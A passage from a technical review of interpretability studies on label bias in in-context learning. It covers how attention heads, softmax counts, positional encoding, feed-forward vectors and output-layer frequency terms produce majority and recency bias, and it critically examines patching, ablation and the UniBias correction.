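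The experiment has no comparison with randomly chosen heads, but the effect is probably too large for that to matter. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026), masking ten random heads in each of four newer models reduced performance on a different task by only 4% to 5%.

The intact models still showed label bias when the label words were meaningless. On Amazon reviews, GPT-J was right 98.8% of the time when the answer was "bar" and 65.2% when it was "foo". On news topics, it was more accurate for "foo" (99.6%) than for "bar" (83.2%).

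The order of the demonstrations is a more serious problem. In all these prompts, the last two demonstrations have the correct label. A head that copies the most recent label regardless of the query would therefore raise accuracy, and both rankings could select it. Head 16.29 would look useful on such prompts.

In a later test, Yu and Ananiadou put the same demonstrations in four different orders. Llama-7B's accuracy on news topics had a standard deviation of 0.42 across these orders. For four accuracies, that means the highest and lowest differed by at least 0.73, so accuracy in the worst order was at most 27%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Recency bias therefore accounts for a good deal of the 87.6% baseline.

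### Attention weights and copied content

Yu and Ananiadou measured attention and copied content separately to see which drives the twelve heads. On prompts where "foo" is correct, the "foo" heads in Llama-7B put 0.74 of their attention on "foo" label words and 0.05 on "bar" label words. The content they copy is almost symmetrical, scoring +0.61 towards "foo" from the "foo" positions and −0.57 from the "bar" positions, so these heads push towards "foo" because they attend more to the "foo" positions.

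The "bar" heads in the same model work differently. They put more attention on "foo" label words (0.37) than on "bar" label words (0.20), but they still push towards "bar" because they copy a nearly neutral signal from "foo" positions (−0.08) and a stronger push towards "bar" from "bar" positions (−0.66). Heads like these can push towards "bar" strongly or weakly but hardly ever towards "foo". Their average push is not zero even on a balanced set of queries, so the model stays balanced only if other heads cancel it. This fits the results in the table, where removing one group left the other group's push unopposed.

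Yu and Ananiadou then swapped the labels of the demonstrations, which changed the correct answer from "foo" to "bar". In the "foo" heads, attention to "foo" label words fell by 22% in Llama-7B and 43% in GPT-J. In the "bar" heads, attention to "bar" label words rose by 91% in Llama-7B and 86% in GPT-J. The copied content at those positions changed in a direction that would have opposed the new answer. It changed less than the attention did, except in the "foo" heads of Llama-7B, where it changed slightly more (27% against 22%). They concluded from this that the change in attention causes the change in the answer.

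They explain it as a similarity search in which the query and key matrices compare the new text with each demonstration, and the labels of similar demonstrations get more attention. But the swap also moved "foo" from the last two demonstrations to the first two. A preference for recent positions would produce the same changes in attention, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

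### How the softmax produces majority label bias

A head gives each position j a score s_j, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights by dividing each e^{s_j} by the sum over all positions. Suppose that, for a given query, every "foo" label word has the score s_foo and every "bar" label word has s_bar. If there are n_foo and n_bar of them, then

$$\log\frac{A_{\text{foo}}}{A_{\text{bar}}} = \log\frac{n_{\text{foo}}}{n_{\text{bar}}} + \left(s_{\text{foo}} - s_{\text{bar}}\right)$$

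The other tokens in the prompt also receive attention, but they cancel out of the ratio. The head tells the classes apart by the difference between the scores, which depends on the query. The ratio of the counts depends only on the demonstrations, so a majority of one label shifts the head's attention toward that label by the same amount on every query.

In an invented example, a head gives a score of 1 to label words whose demonstrations match the query and 0 to the others. It copies both labels equally well (w_foo = 1, w_bar = −1) and attends to nothing else.

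| Demonstrations | Class of the query | Attention on "foo" | Attention on "bar" | Push towards "foo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two "foo", two "bar" | foo | 0.73 | 0.27 | +0.46 |
| Two "foo", two "bar" | bar | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| One "foo", two "bar" | foo | 0.58 | 0.42 | +0.15 |
| One "foo", two "bar" | bar | 0.16 | 0.84 | −0.69 |

Removing one "foo" demonstration changes the head's average push from 0 to −0.27. The difference between its pushes on the two queries falls only from 0.92 to 0.84, so the head still separates the classes almost as well as before, but it now favours "bar" on average.

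Yu and Ananiadou tested this by removing the last "foo" demonstration from each prompt whose answer was "foo". In both models, attention to "foo" label words fell in the "foo" heads, and attention to "bar" label words rose in the "bar" heads. The direction of this result is nearly guaranteed, because removing one position from a softmax raises the weight of every remaining position unless the scores also change. The result confirms that the mechanism operates in these heads, but it doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for all of majority label bias.

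Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked how well heads in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B follow such a formula. Their version includes the first token of the prompt, which receives the attention that these heads do not put on labels. They fitted constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations, divided evenly among two to six classes. The formula then gave the attention on matching labels to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama.

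With eighteen demonstrations, the same constants predicted too much attention for over 90% of the heads. One head in Qwen put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine. Each head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which is spread over more labels when demonstrations are added. The softmax account is therefore more reliable when the mix of labels changes than when the prompt length changes.

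Even at a fixed length, bias in the answers does not rise in proportion to the tilt in attention. With eight demonstrations, the count term is 0.5 for a split of five to three, 1.1 for six to two and 1.9 for seven to one, but Reif and Schwartz found that the imbalance had little effect on the answers until one label had at most one demonstration. Other parts of the model may cancel the smaller tilts, or the heads may not treat all demonstrations of a class alike.

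### How position enters the attention score

The derivation so far does not account for the demonstrations' positions. Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to the effect of position on the attention scores in both shallow and deeper layers. In shallow layers, the last position in the prompt gathers information from the query and the demonstrations, possibly more from the demonstrations nearby. The deeper heads then compare this mixture with each demonstration, so the recent ones look more similar than they should. The deeper heads' attention scores also directly favour later positions.

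They describe position as an embedding that the model adds to its input, which is how GPT-2 works. Llama-7B and GPT-J use rotary encoding instead, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their position. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, write the resulting score between positions i and j as

$$s_{ij} = x_i W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$$

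where R depends only on the distance i − j. Position and content are multiplied together here, so there is no separate positional term to subtract. Removing the effect of position presumably means computing the score without the rotation.

Suppose a query vector and a key vector have two dimensions, point the same way and have a dot product of 5. Suppose also that the position encoding rotates one relative to the other by 0.01 radians per token of distance. The score is then 5 cos(0.1), or 4.98, at 10 tokens and 5 cos(0.6), or 4.13, at 60 tokens. After the softmax, a label word 10 tokens away gets 2.3 times as much attention as an equally relevant one 60 tokens away. If the two vectors pointed in opposite directions, the more distant label word would get more attention. Whether a head attends more to recent demonstrations therefore depends on its weights and the text as well as on the encoding.

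As an approximation, one can still split each score into a match with the query and a bonus r_j for position. The formula from the last section then becomes

$$\log\frac{A_{\text{foo}}}{A_{\text{bar}}} = \log\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{foo}} e^{r_j}}{\sum_{j \in \text{bar}} e^{r_j}} + \left(s_{\text{foo}} - s_{\text{bar}}\right)$$

where s_foo and s_bar now stand for the match alone. The count of each label has become a weighted count in which recent demonstrations weigh more, so majority and recency bias come from the same term. Head 16.29 behaves as if this term outweighed the match with the query, and head 16.19 as if the term were close to zero.

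Suppose the bonuses for four demonstrations are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The term is +0.4 when the labels are in the order bar, bar, foo, foo, and −0.4 when that order is reversed. Reversing the order therefore shifts the log-ratio by 0.8, slightly more than the 0.69 shift from removing one of two "foo" demonstrations.

Bonuses of this size are realistic. Gao and Gao found that the scores rose by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first to the last of twelve demonstrations. However, other heads in the same models make the most recent label less likely and largely cancel the effect.

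Yu and Ananiadou moved the two "foo" demonstrations to the front of the prompt without changing the query or the correct answer. Attention to "foo" label words fell in the "foo" heads, and attention to "bar" label words rose in the "bar" heads. Only the order had changed, so a difference in content cannot explain these shifts. When they removed position from the twelve heads' attention scores, attention to nearby demonstrations fell and attention to distant ones rose. This supports a direct effect of position in the deeper heads.

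### Two corrections and their limits

To counter majority label bias, Yu and Ananiadou strengthen the rarer label. They take what the twelve heads copy from that label's positions, multiply it by 0.03 times the ratio of the larger label count to the smaller, and add the result to the final vector, bypassing the remaining layers.

To test this, they removed one "foo" or one "bar" demonstration from prompts with two to four demonstrations per label, and added up the two changes in accuracy. The correction reduced the average total in Llama-7B from 14 to 10 percentage points, a 29.1% reduction. The reduction in GPT-J was 14.9%, which makes the average across the two models 22%. On financial news, the correction made GPT-J slightly more sensitive to the missing demonstration.

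The correction for recency bias recomputes the output of the twelve heads without the effect of position and passes the result to the final vector. The test used four orders of the same demonstrations, two ending with the label "foo" and two with "bar". The standard deviation of accuracy across the orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. Both tests measure stability, so a correction could do well on them without making the model more accurate.

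Most of the order effect remains, about three quarters of it in Llama-7B and nine tenths in GPT-J. The attention weights of the twelve heads stabilised more than the answers did, with their standard deviation falling by about 40%, but they still changed with the order. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining effect to the shallower layers, where the last position gathers its information before the twelve heads use it. They did not test this directly. The argument is that position no longer affects the scores inside the twelve heads, so any remaining difference in their attention must already be present in their inputs.

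Differences in the inputs could also arise at the demonstrations. Each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so information can pass from earlier demonstrations to later ones but not back. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this by blocking attention between demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B. On ordinary tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the heads whose combined output indicates which task to perform still attended more to later demonstrations.

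The bias therefore doesn't require attention between demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, such attention even reduced the bias, moving the centre of attention forward by about half a demonstration. The last position could still attend to every demonstration in these runs, so the result is compatible with Yu and Ananiadou's explanation.

Causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, is also unlikely to cause recency bias when its effect accumulates over many layers. Wu and colleagues prove that in a simplified transformer with only attention layers and no positional encoding, the first token's influence grows with depth until it dominates. This happens because early tokens influence later ones both directly and through every token in between. The effect works against the preference for nearby tokens that positional encoding creates within a single layer.

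Layer normalisation, as well as positional encoding, may cause recency bias in the shallow layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) cites a result that layer normalisation makes the attention scores in the second layer favour recent tokens, so removing the rotation from every head might still leave some recency bias.

Experiments on newer models give the shallow-layer explanation mixed support. Jiao and colleagues looked for heads that attend unevenly to the demonstrations and whose output changes sharply when a demonstration at a favoured position is wrong. In Qwen3-4B, most of these heads were in the early and middle layers. Masking such heads made the damage from a wrong demonstration depend moderately less on its position. The tasks involved inferring an arithmetic operator or the meaning of invented words, so this is evidence of position effects in general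 rather than of a preference for the last label.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) instead found that recency bias increases steadily with depth. They measured how much each input position contributes to next-word prediction through each layer. Recent words often matter most for that task, so the pattern may not hold for labelled demonstrations. If it does, some of the remaining order effect could come from deep heads that were not among the selected twelve and so kept their original attention scores.

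## Whether a few heads or many carry the bias

The twelve heads that Yu and Ananiadou selected explain only part of the order effect, so it is unclear how many heads a label bias depends on. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports that four attention heads can undo most of an extreme label bias in a small model. Gao and Gao found that no single head matters much in models three to four times as large, and that about two dozen heads work against recency bias.

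### When every demonstration has the same label

Liu's main task is to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". Each prompt has eight demonstrations. In the test condition, all eight are labeled "cat" and the query describes a dog, while the control condition has a balanced mix of labels. The six models come from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and have 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. They preferred "dog" for 51% to 86% of the dog queries with balanced labels, but when every demonstration was labeled "cat", the figure fell to 12% in Llama-3.2-3B and to 0% or 1% in the others. Three more tasks, with labels such as "hot" and "cold", gave similar results.

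These figures leave out the cat queries, which a model that always answers "cat" gets right. If half the queries were cats, its accuracy would be close to 50%. The preference for "cat" counts as label bias under the definition used here because it does not depend on the query. But it is a less obvious error than a preference that appears with balanced demonstrations, since a prompt whose demonstrations are all labelled "cat" arguably suggests a task with a constant answer.

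The collapse resembles the threshold that Reif and Schwartz saw for uneven mixes of labels. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on dog queries was 42% with seven "cat" demonstrations and one "dog" demonstration, and 0% with eight "cat" demonstrations. Recency outweighed the seven-to-one majority when Liu placed the "dog" demonstration just before the query, which raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect.

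Liu argues that the models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of allowed answers. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, the models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The low figure for "dog" is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a related test with four animal labels, the models gave the correct word at most 0.2% even without demonstrations. When "dog" was the one animal missing from the demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still gave it 35% and 41%, so the list is not a strict limit.

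### Patching the collapse in Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8 heads each. Liu ran every query once after uniform demonstrations and once after balanced ones, then copied attention outputs at the last position from the balanced run into the uniform run. Liu scored each of these patches by its recovery, the share it closes of the gap between the two runs in the probability of "dog".

Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 raised this probability from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. The recovery was 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%. Patching feed-forward outputs instead recovered only 6% at layer 7 and nothing at layer 11.

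Patching enough layers guarantees a high recovery. Both prompts end in the same token, and the last position receives information from the rest of the prompt only through attention. Copying the attention output of all 16 layers would therefore reproduce the balanced answer exactly, even in an untrained model. Gao and Gao prove a similar result for one of their own patches and treat it only as a check on their code.

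Three layers are enough. Liu tried all 560 possible sets of three layers, which recovered 18% on average, and only 1.4% of the sets recovered more than 80%. The set with layers 7, 10 and 11 came second, and all ten of the best sets included layer 7.

Liu then tested the same three layers on 20 random orders of the demonstrations, divided into four groups. The mean recovery was 102.9%. One group overlapped with the orders used to rank the 560 sets, and the other three averaged 98.2%. Every order rearranged the same eight demonstrations. The layers keep their role when the order changes, but the test does not show whether they would keep it with new demonstrations.

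To narrow the effect down to specific heads, Liu patched each of the 128 heads alone, ranked them by recovery, and then patched the top-ranked ones together. Head 10.5 below is head 5 in layer 10.

| Heads patched together | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 10.5 | 16.7% |
| 10.5 and 8.0 | 39.1% |
| 10.5, 8.0, 7.2 and 10.4 | 87.6% |
| These four and the next four | 129.8% |

None of the four heads recovers more than 16.7% alone, but together they recover far more than four times that. Liu describes their effects as more than additive, but the probability scale alone can produce this pattern. As log-odds increase steadily, probability rises slowly near zero and faster towards one half. If four heads each added the same amount to the log-odds of "dog", patching one, two, three and four of them would recover 11%, 30%, 60% and 100%.

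Layer 11 is hard to explain if only a few heads carry the bias. Patching the whole layer recovers 42.4%, yet none of the eight best heads is in it, so its effect must come from several weaker heads acting together. The effect is even more spread out in Llama-3.2-1B, where no single layer recovers more than 6.7% but the best five layers together recover 89%.

Liu also applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In the middle layers, "dog" scored above "cat" for nearly all dog queries, regardless of the demonstrations. By layer 14, the share of dog queries for which this was true had fallen to 0% with uniform labels, and it was later 49% with balanced labels. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. But the test includes only dog queries, so a middle layer that scored "dog" above "cat" for every query would also get a perfect result. Testing cat queries at the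 same layers would show whether the model had computed the right answer or just favored "dog".

### Sufficient to restore the answer, not necessary for the bias

Before patching single heads, Liu had used direct logit attribution to find the heads that promote "cat" most strongly. Setting the top two, heads 10.5 and 11.2, to zero left the probability of "dog" near zero after uniform demonstrations and also lowered accuracy after balanced ones. Liu concludes that these two heads promote labels in general, and that the few heads found by patching are sufficient but not necessary for the bias, because other routes produce it when those heads are removed.

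Patching balanced-prompt outputs into four heads is sufficient to restore most of the right answer, while the ablation shows that two heads are not necessary for the wrong answer. Only head 10.5 is in both groups, so the four patched heads have not been ablated together.

The same four heads could give both results even without backup routes. In an invented example, each of them adds 0.5 to the margin in favour of "dog" after balanced demonstrations and subtracts 0.5 after uniform ones, while the rest of the model subtracts 1 in both cases.

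| Demonstrations | Four heads | Their total | Rest of the model | Margin for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Intact | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Uniform | Intact | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Uniform | Patched from the balanced run | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Uniform | Set to zero | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Balanced | Set to zero | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Patching restores "dog", zeroing does not, and zeroing makes the balanced prompt fail. Liu reports the same three results. The patch removes the heads' evidence for "cat" and also adds evidence for "dog", while zeroing can only remove evidence. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the general rule that the effect of a patch depends on the difference between a component's outputs in the two runs. The effect of an ablation depends on the component's output in the run being changed, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

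Backup routes are still a possible explanation, since removing one of two redundant heads leaves the bias in place. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe the opposite case, an AND gate, in which a behaviour needs both heads. Removing either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a search that restores components one by one will miss such a pair or find only one of the two.

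*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats a successful patch as proof of one way to control the behaviour, but not necessarily the only way, and recommends patching in both directions. Liu's four heads were patched in only one direction. The other test would copy their outputs from a uniform prompt into a balanced one and check whether the model starts to answer "cat".

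Liu links the failed ablation to the "Hydra effect", in which other components appear to compensate for a missing one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler account of such compensation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict in true-or-false judgements. They then varied the signal in these neurons from full strength through zero to fully reversed, and measured how later components responded.

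Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of those counteracted it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. The 52 components were therefore already counteracting the signal in the intact model, and an ablation only stops them from doing so.

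Suppose a head raises the margin in favour of "cat" by 1 nat, and a later component responds to the head's output by lowering the margin by 0.6. Removing the head also removes that response, so the margin changes by only 0.4. The ablation would make the head look less than half as strong as it is, even though no other component has become active to replace it. It is unknown whether later components counteract the label heads in Pythia-1B in this way.

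On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, copying an activation from the opposite prompt reverses the signal completely. Where zero-ablation and mean-ablation fall on that scale depends on the data, so two ablations of the same head can differ in strength. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Removing these heads' influence entirely weakened the copying more than replacing their attention with an average did.

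### Readers and brakes in larger models

Gao and Gao worked mainly with the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32). Their prompts have equal numbers of demonstrations for two classes and mostly use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In their account, heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration into the residual stream at its label word. At the end of the prompt, about ninety upper-layer heads, which they call readers, compare the class of the query with these stored classes and copy the labels that match.

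The reader heads favor recent label words, which would give the model a recency bias. Another 24 heads, called brakes, push the model's output away from the label seen last. Gao and Gao selected both groups on one sample of prompts, mean-ablated them on a fresh sample, and compared the effect with that of ablating an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The table gives the change, in nats, in the correct label's margin over the other label.

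| Model | Demonstrations | 20 readers removed | 20 random heads removed | 24 brakes removed | 24 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | −0.74 | +0.02 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | −0.56 | 0.00 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

The 95% intervals for all four chosen groups exclude zero, though Llama's are wide (−1.01 to −0.12 for the readers and +1.12 to +2.67 for the brakes). With six demonstrations, removing Llama's brakes added only 0.57, and removing its readers had no detectable effect. In a third model, SmolLM3-3B, removing 20 readers from prompts with four demonstrations reduced the bias by 1.32 nats, compared with 0.05 for random heads.

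The same roles appear in all three models, but different heads fill them. Readers occupy layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen and layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama. The effects are also more concentrated in some models than in others. When Gao and Gao changed the class of a demonstration's text, 20 readers carried about 60% of the effect on the answer in Qwen, about half in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the effect of demonstration order.

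Gao and Gao report that removing Qwen's brakes nearly triples the margin but also leaves the model favouring whichever label came last, so the rise of 1.39 nats does not mean that Qwen would be less biased without them. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin of the correct label is 0.7 in the intact model, whether or not the last demonstration has that label. Without the brakes, it becomes 3.1 when the last label is correct and 1.1 when it is wrong, so the average triples to 2.1. Measured towards the last label, the margins are now +3.1 and −1.1, so b(C) has gone from 0 to +1.0.

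The brake heads also seem to do more than correct for recency. If they pushed against only the last label, they would lower the correct label's margin when the last label is correct and raise it when the last label is wrong. If those cases were equally common, removing the push would leave the average margin unchanged. A large rise in the average margin suggests that the brake heads oppose whatever label the reader heads are copying, and Gao and Gao compare them to heads known to suppress copying.

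A further experiment did not explain where the brakes come from. Gao and Gao expected extra training on prompts with many demonstrations, where recency bias lowers accuracy, to strengthen the brakes. After 400 training steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after the same amount of training on shorter prompts.

### How many heads it takes to write an answer

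A head can change the final margin directly only by what it adds to the residual stream. Gao and Gao write the limit as

$$\text{direct contribution} \le \frac{m\,\lVert W_{OV}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

where m is the attention that the head gives to the relevant label words, and Δv is the difference between the vectors stored at the two kinds of label word. W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, w is the direction in the stream that separates the two labels in the final scores, and ρ is the scale of the final stream. A head with perfectly aimed attention still cannot exceed this limit.

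In Qwen, the average margin was 0.68 nats, and reversing the class of the query changed it by 1.33 nats. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats in either direction, so a head's contribution could change by at most 0.4 nats, from −0.2 to +0.2. If the heads' direct contributions account for the whole change, at least four heads must take part. In fact, 14 heads produced half of the change and 46 produced 80%.

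The minimum number of heads depends on the size of the label bias. In a model with this limit, it would take at least five heads to write a b(C) of 1 nat directly, while one head could write a bias of 0.15 nats.

The limit does not apply to a head's effect through later layers. In Qwen, heads 22.10 and 23.26 write the query's class into the residual stream just before most of the readers. Copying their outputs from a prompt with a query of the other class produced 40% of the change in the answer, because the readers act on what these two heads write. Jiao and colleagues found a similar dependence with conflicting demonstrations. A single wrong demonstration lowered their models' accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and masking a few heads improved performance by more than 10%. Masking the early heads most sensitive to the wrong demonstration also reduced late heads' support for the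 wrong rule.

Qwen needs many readers partly because each has limited output and partly because some must supply information that others lack. When Gao and Gao doubled the output of three strong readers, the margin rose by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, depending on the labels. They then removed the other 17 readers in their group of 20, which lowered the margin by 0.50 to 0.89 nats. Quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered about half of this loss with one kind of label and very little with the other. Multiplying their output by eight made the results worse.

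Another way to count the heads is to keep a chosen set and replace the outputs of all the others at the last position. With 79 heads kept, the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare labels such as "zorp", and from 0.55 to 0.27 for "foo" and "bar". With 189 heads kept, a sixth of the total, the margin was higher than in the intact model, partly because many of the replaced heads had been reducing it. These counts depend on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used average outputs from ordinary text instead of from similar prompts, their chosen heads did no better than random ones.

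Liu's four heads are 3% of the 128 in Pythia-1B, and the 46 heads in Qwen are 4% of its 1,152, so the two results are more similar as shares than as counts. The measures differ, so the match may be partly luck, but model size does seem to matter. Across four sizes of Qwen3, the effect of removing the strongest reader fell from 22% of the margin at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion. Gao and Gao also trained a model with 32 heads on a synthetic version of the task, and one or two readers were enough.

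### Heads too weak to find one at a time

Testing heads one at a time can miss a strong joint effect, as the brakes in Llama-3.2-3B show. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 in turn. No removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of them changed it by 0.03 or less. Yet the margin rose by 1.90 nats when they jointly removed the 24 heads whose individual removals raised it most.

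Adding up the heads' individual effects would probably not have predicted this either. Only 17 heads had an effect above 0.03, and some of those were readers. If nine of the 17 were brakes with the maximum effect of 0.12, and the other 15 brakes each had an effect of 0.03, the total would be about 1.5 nats.

The ranking from the search was still useful because it put the right heads near the top. Gao and Gao removed the top-ranked heads together on new prompts and compared the results with those from removing random groups. This avoided the error of discarding every head below some minimum effect before testing any group.

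UniBias removes heads in groups, but each head must individually pass three thresholds to be included. Many heads with a weak bias in the same direction could each fail to meet them and stay in the model. Lowering the thresholds would include these heads, but also unrelated ones.

### Whether UniBias would flag a brake

Zhou and colleagues flag a head if its label logits have a high enough sum, are spread far enough apart, and vary little between queries. None of these tests checks whether the head favors the same labels as the model does overall. A head that offsets a bias can therefore get the same scores as one that causes it.

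In this example, the last demonstration in the prompt has the label "foo". The heads below are invented, and the thresholds are the illustrative ones used earlier for feed-forward vectors: a sum above 1, a spread above 0.2 and a variation below 0.1. The variation is the sum of the standard deviations divided by the sum of the means.

| Head | Average logits ("foo", "bar") | Sum | Spread | Variation | Push towards "foo" | Flagged |
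|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last label | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Brake that raises "bar" more than "foo" | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Brake that lowers "foo" | (−0.8, 0) | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.8 | No |
| Brake that depends on the query | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.8 | No |

All three brakes have the same average effect on the margin. The brake that lowers "foo" escapes only because its logits sum to a negative number, as the suppressing vector's do in the earlier example.

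The last brake writes (0.1, 1.5) when the query belongs to "foo" and (0.7, 0.9) when it belongs to "bar", so it fails the low variance test. This may be the most realistic case, because a head that opposes the copied label should push harder against "foo" when the readers copy "foo". Gao and Gao did not compute the UniBias scores, so we don't know which row a real brake resembles.

The search for thresholds gives some protection. Suppose the model contains the copying head, the flagged brake and other components that add 0.2 towards "foo", so that b(C) is +0.2. Masking only the brake would raise b(C) to +1.0, and the search would reject that choice because it selects the thresholds that give the most even average scores. But it could not mask only the copying head, because the two heads have identical scores and every set of thresholds includes both or neither. Masking both leaves b(C) at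 +0.2. If the brake responds to the copied label, as the opposing components in Ahmad and colleagues' work respond to their signal, masking the copying head would also weaken the brake, and these sums would be inexact.

The search could also mask a brake to fix an unrelated bias. If the model prefers "bar" for some other reason and b(C) is −0.5, removing a brake that pushes against "foo" by 0.8 changes b(C) to +0.3. This makes the scores more even, so the search accepts the mask. On a prompt ending in "bar", the same mask would remove a needed push against "bar".

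Whether a brake causes or corrects a bias can depend on the number of demonstrations. Gao and Gao found that with twelve demonstrations, Qwen's brakes roughly cancel the readers' bias toward recent labels, but with six, the brakes cause a bias against the last label. Masking them would therefore create a bias in the twelve-demonstration prompts and could remove one in the six-demonstration prompts.

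## Preference for a label word before any example is read

Reader and brake heads act on the labels in the demonstrations, so they cannot explain vanilla label bias in a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the query and a template such as "Review: … Sentiment:".

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of this bias in the feed-forward layers, because the value vectors there are the same in every prompt. Many vectors that favour the same label word could add up to a preference that does not depend on context.

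### Adding up the feed-forward vectors

Zhou and colleagues tested this idea in Llama-2 7B using only the model's weights. They multiplied every value vector by the unembedding matrix and kept the vectors with a label word among their ten highest-scoring tokens. For each label word, they added up the logits from these vectors and compared the sum with how often the model predicted that word on SST-2 in a zero-shot prompt.

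"Positive" had a higher sum than "negative", and the model predicted it more often. Both differences were larger for "good" and "bad". But "disappointed" had a higher sum than "satisfied", and the model predicted it more often.

The sums therefore had the right direction for all three pairs and the right order for the first two. Unrelated numbers would match equally well about one time in sixteen (one in eight for the three directions, times one in two for the order). Zhou and colleagues treat the sums as the cause of the predictions, but they did not remove these particular vectors to see whether the preference disappeared.

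How often a model predicts a word is also only a rough measure of its bias. Suppose the margins on a set of queries follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.5 nats in favour of "positive". The model answers "positive" on 84% of the queries if the standard deviation is 0.5, but on only 60% if it is 2. The larger difference for "good" and "bad" could therefore mean that the model separates the reviews less well with those words, rather than that it has a stronger bias.

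### What the sum leaves out

The sum leaves out the coefficients that scale each vector's label logits, which is the same as setting them all to 1. In this invented example, the result has the wrong sign.

| Vector | Logit for "positive" minus logit for "negative" | Coefficient | Actual push towards "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2.0 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Second | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Third | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
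| Total | +1.5 | | −1.8 |

Llama-2's gated feed-forward layers produce some negative coefficients. The coefficients also change with the prompt, so fixed vectors can produce a bias that depends on the demonstrations. Gao and Gao found that the last feed-forward layers in Qwen3-4B act as a prior towards the label the model has seen most often.

The top-ten rule also distorts the sums. It keeps mostly large, positive logits, so a word's sum may largely reflect how many vectors have that word near the top of their lists.

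Other parts of the model can also push towards the same label on every query. The template doesn't change between queries, so a head that attends to the word "Sentiment" could write nearly the same thing each time. The residual stream at the last position also always starts from the same token embedding. A researcher could compare these sources by averaging what each component adds to the margin across zero-shot queries.

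### Word frequency at the output layer

A preference for a word could also arise where the model turns its final residual stream into scores. Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for favouring common words when the context gives little information about the next word, and several studies have looked for where models store word frequencies.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found one such place in GPT-2 and BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The final normalisation in these models adds a learned bias vector just before the output matrix. The vector is the same for every input, so it raises or lowers each word's score by a fixed amount. In GPT-2 small, this amount correlated with the word's frequency (Spearman's ρ = 0.78).

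Removing the vector from GPT-2 small moved its average predictions much further from the word frequencies in the training text. The KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, rose from 0.14 to 0.83, but in GPT-2 XL it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. Llama-2's normalisation has no bias vector, so this mechanism cannot explain the results in Llama-2 7B. The mechanism could contribute slightly in GPT-2 XL, and UniBias could not remove that contribution because it masks only heads and feed-forward vectors.

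Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found feed-forward units that adjust the influence of word frequency. They replaced the activation of each unit in the last layer of Pythia 410M with its average, then repeated the test while holding fixed the part of the output scores that follows word frequency. For some units, holding this part fixed removed much of the effect of the replacement, so these units act largely by making common words more or less likely. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B have the same kind of unit.

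Raising the activation of one of these units, number 417 in layer 23, lowers the scores of common words and brings the model's predictions closer to the word frequencies. According to Stolfo and colleagues, this is because the model on average predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants.

The top-ten rule would probably miss a feed-forward vector that raises every word's score in proportion to the word's log-frequency. Commas and articles would be at the top of its list, not "positive" or "negative", but it could still favour the more common of two label words.

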